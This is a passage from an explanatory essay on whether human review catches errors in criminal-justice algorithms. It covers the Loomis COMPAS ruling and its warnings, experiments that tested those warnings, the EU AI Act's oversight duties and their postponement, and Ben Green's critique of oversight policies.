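Like the wrongful arrests, these incidents do not give an error rate, but related research offers some clues. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Polish legal experts marked AI answers to the qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber. The answers were factually correct 72 per cent of the time on average across the models, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40 per cent of the time. The experts said the text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". It is encouraging that they found serious errors, but their task was to look for them, and a prosecutor with a full caseload may read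 much less closely.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested models on Indian law and found a high-confidence error rate of up to 31.7 per cent on recent changes to statutes. A model's apparent confidence is therefore a poor guide to what needs checking. The paper also surveyed 380 law students and found that those who had encountered invented citations reported checking more often. The experience may have made them more careful, but students who check more will also find more invented citations. The survey relied on self-reports and did not measure whether students caught errors. The paper leaves the study of practising lawyers and judges to future research.

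*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) comes from a collaboration with judges and staff at the Los Angeles County Superior Court, but it concerns civil cases. For a direct test in criminal justice, researchers could plant known errors in the drafts that prosecutors or officers review, much like the known matches that White and colleagues suggested for face searches. Someone would have to remove the errors before anyone filed the documents.

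## Rules that rely on human review: the Wisconsin warning and the EU AI Act

Courts and lawmakers who worry about errors in criminal justice software usually require a person to review its output. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court required written warnings for judges who see a COMPAS score, and researchers have tested these warnings. The EU AI Act goes further and requires developers to build systems that people can oversee effectively, but this requirement does not apply yet and the Act's effect is still unknown.

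### Eric Loomis and the secret formula

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

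Eric Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered his three complaints about his COMPAS score in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He said that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret, that using the score meant judging him by the behaviour of a group, and that the score took his sex into account.

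The court rejected all three. On accuracy, the justices pointed out that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score misleading.

That would have helped if a clerk had entered another man's arrests, but not if the software had applied the wrong formula to correct answers, as the Dutch probation software did for seven years.

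The justices did not know how COMPAS worked either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers about it and got few answers. The two sides disagreed about how it used a defendant's sex. The company that developed COMPAS had asked to submit a brief, but the court refused, which Abrahamson called a mistake.

### Considering a score without relying on it

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence to give. It also barred judges from treating a score as the decisive factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and it required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

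These limits are difficult to apply, partly because the court also said that judges may use the score to divert low-risk offenders from prison. A judge who does so is using it to help decide whom to imprison. One way to reconcile the two rules is to let judges use the score only as a reason against prison. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote in a separate opinion that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. An appeal court that has only the judge's written reasons may struggle to tell which the judge did.

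The judge who sentenced Loomis later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given it little or no weight. The judge may have been right, but people cannot reliably report how much a number has anchored their judgement.

The judge's other reasons were also less independent of the COMPAS score than they look. According to the company's guide, COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, and the judge cited Loomis's history as a separate reason. A judge who treats a high score as confirmation of what the criminal record already suggests counts much of the same evidence twice.

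### Five cautions and no error rate

Any sentencing report that includes a COMPAS score must now list the limits on its use. The court also required these cautions:

- The company has not disclosed how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
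- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study in Wisconsin. Tools also need constant monitoring as populations change.
- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update the list of cautions as new research appeared. But the list does not include an error rate, and a judge cannot tell from it which scores to doubt. If a Black defendant has a score of 8, the judge learns that it may be too high, but not whether 7 or 4 would be more accurate.

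A general warning can therefore reduce trust in a tool without helping anyone find its errors. A judge who responds by rejecting the tool's answers at random will do more harm than good if it is usually right.

### Testing the warnings

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's solution. They asked 878 American laypeople with jury experience to assess defendants from 50 past cases. The researchers knew which defendants had reoffended within two years. Some participants saw the Wisconsin warnings with the machine's advice. Others saw a version in simpler language, or also learned that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

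The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. This can easily happen when people turn an estimate into a yes-or-no decision. Someone who refuses bail whenever she thinks the risk is above 50 per cent will refuse it at both 70 and 60 per cent.

Warned participants also did not get better at identifying the defendants who reoffended, as they should have if the warnings had led them to reject mainly wrong advice. The study therefore gives no sign that warnings helped people tell wrong advice from right. Simpler language and information about the machine's low accuracy made essentially no difference, so the difficulty of the court's wording was probably not the only problem.

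A smaller online experiment with 225 people had a similar result. Participants predicted reoffending correctly 54.2 per cent of the time without a COMPAS score, 51.0 per cent with the score alone, and 53.5 per cent with both the score and the caution about minority offenders. Neither the score nor the caution made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

The same researchers then raised or lowered the scores by up to three points. Participants who saw the lowered scores rated the defendants' risk at 3.9 out of 10 on average, while those who saw the raised scores rated the same defendants at 6.0. A score can therefore influence people considerably without making them more accurate.

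Judges usually know more about the defendant than the laypeople in these experiments did, so a warning might prompt them to look for a reason to depart from the score. But judges will also see the same warning in case after case and may stop reading it. The experiments are better evidence of how a warning affects someone who has only a short profile and a score than of how it affects a judge.

### What the AI Act asks of reviewers

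The EU AI Act regulates software more strictly if it belongs to a "high-risk" category. Several of the Act's categories cover criminal justice:

| High-risk use | Example |
|---|---|
| Assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime | VioGén |
| Assessing the risk of offending or reoffending | RisCanvi, OxRec |
| Identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data | Searching a database for a face from security video |
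| Evaluating the reliability of evidence | Software that rates a witness statement |
| Helping judges interpret facts and apply the law | Software that suggests how a law applies to a case |

The Act separately bans software that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The high-risk list does not mention drafting police reports, so a product such as Draft One may fall outside it.

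The Act applies to the examples in the table only if they also count as AI. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the Dutch inspectors and probation services already disagree about whether OxRec counts. RisCanvi's older formulas, whose weights experts chose by hand, could raise the same dispute. The distinction is odd, since staff can defer to a hand-made formula as easily as to a machine learning model.

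Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must enable reviewers to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Reviewers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

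The requirements about understanding the system are the most promising. A display showing how the tool weighted each answer might have helped the Dutch probation officers and the Catalan psychologist who lacked this information.

The power to disregard an output adds less, because Dutch officers and Catalan prison staff already had it. Awareness of automation bias will probably achieve little on its own, because it resembles the knowledge that the Wisconsin warnings were supposed to give judges. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so an agency could meet many of the article's requirements on paper without knowing whether its staff catch any errors.

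### Two people for a face match

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. An agency may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it.

A second reviewer helps more when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose 100 wrong matches reach the reviewers and each reviewer would accept 20 of them. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept the same wrong match about four times. But suppose ten of the faces look so much like the suspect that everyone accepts them. Each reviewer then accepts ten of the other 90. If those remaining mistakes are independent, both reviewers accept about one of the 90, which brings the total they both accept to about 11.

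The reviewers should also not know each other's answers, since Howard and colleagues found that a label from a person influenced volunteers as much as one from a computer. Even a well-run check will reject some correct matches. In that experiment, volunteers without labels recognised 70 per cent of the pairs that showed the same person, so two such people judging independently would both recognise only 49 per cent.

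EU or national lawmakers can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the rule where they consider the check disproportionate. The exemption can therefore cover the police, whose mistakes may lead to a wrongful arrest.

Another provision bars police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a retrospective biometric search. It leaves unclear whether a witness picking the same face from a line-up counts as enough additional evidence, a question that Detroit's new rules settle.

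### Duties that start in 2027 or 2030

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect less than a week before that date and postponed them. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules for the uses listed above, including Article 14, apply from 2 December 2027. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision.

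Many existing systems have longer to comply. The duties generally do not apply to a system that an agency puts into service before December 2027, unless its design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A prison or police force could therefore keep using an old risk tool for almost four more years before the tool has to meet Article 14. The exemption also gives agencies a reason to postpone a major redesign, even when an old formula needs one.

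The European Union also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations no longer have to ensure that people who work with AI understand it sufficiently, but they must still take measures to support that understanding. The separate requirement to use competent and trained reviewers for high-risk systems will therefore matter more.

### Do these rules ask too much of people?

Ben Green, who ran the forecasting experiments with Chen, argues that such rules rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot do the oversight the policies expect. He also concluded that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to justify using faulty algorithms, because officials can point to a human safeguard that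 does not work.

Green also argues that these policies move blame from the people who build and choose an algorithm to the person who operates it. Experiments with people eligible for jury service give this some support. When an automated system handed control to a human who had little chance of preventing harm, participants mostly blamed the human rather than the machine, its developers or its company. The experiments did not involve risk scores, but a probation officer who approves a miscalculated score is in a similar position.

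One reply is that a power to override still protects people from rare and obvious errors. Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases and uses the wrong person's criminal record in ten of them. A reviewer who corrects eight of those ten raises overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. An experiment could easily miss that improvement, though it would matter a great deal to the eight people. The call workers in Allegheny County resisted miscalculated scores about children, which shows that reviewers can catch such errors when they know the facts behind a score.

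The reply supports a narrower kind of review than most rules describe. If the same reviewer also overrides many ordinary forecasts at random, she could easily introduce more errors than the eight she corrects. Reviewers need the power to reject any output, but agencies may get better results by training them to look for factual errors than by encouraging them to try to predict better than the tool.

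Another reply is that agencies can design better review processes. They can ask for a person's judgement before showing the software's answer, send disagreements between the two to someone else, or plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Green's evidence that people oversee algorithms badly under current arrangements does not prove that they would also do badly under redesigned ones.

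But this reply accepts much of Green's argument. He wants agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether they go ahead. He calls this institutional oversight. The remaining disagreement is largely about who has to provide the evidence and when. It seems reasonable to ask the agency to provide it in advance, because the agency chose the software and a defendant cannot test the staff who review its output. But a test before adoption may not predict how staff behave after years of routine use.

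### What defendants can contest

Under the Wisconsin ruling, a defendant can see his scores and check the answers behind them, but he cannot see how the scores are calculated. Abrahamson thought a judge who considers a risk tool should go further and explain its relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would give the defendant something specific to dispute.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right does not include access to the system's formula, and other laws can restrict it.

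The right may also leave a gap in cases like the Dutch one, because it applies to decisions taken by the organisation that uses the system. If a probation service calculates the score but a judge decides the sentence, the service may have made no decision that it has to explain. The defendant would then depend on national rules about access to the case file. Even if he gets the file, he will probably need an expert to find a fault in the calculation, and many defendants cannot afford to hire one.

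People seem to care whether a human takes part in a decision. In an experiment on several kinds of public decision, including predictive policing and refugee placement, participants compared arrangements ranging from full human discretion to full automation. They considered decisions fairest when a machine made a prediction and a human was closely involved, and least fair when the machine decided alone. Beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference. Participants viewed purely human decisions less favourably in predictive policing than in the other settings.

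These ratings suggest that many people would accept a judge who uses an algorithm if she stays closely involved. But they measure how fair a procedure seems, not how many errors the human corrects. An agency could make its decisions seem fairer by adding a reviewer who changes nothing, which is the false reassurance that worries Green.

People's objections to an algorithm may also have little effect on what they decide. In a mock-trial study, participants raised ethical concerns about machine learning risk assessments and advised against using them in sentencing. Yet the punishments they recommended did not depend on whether the assessment came from machine learning or an expert.
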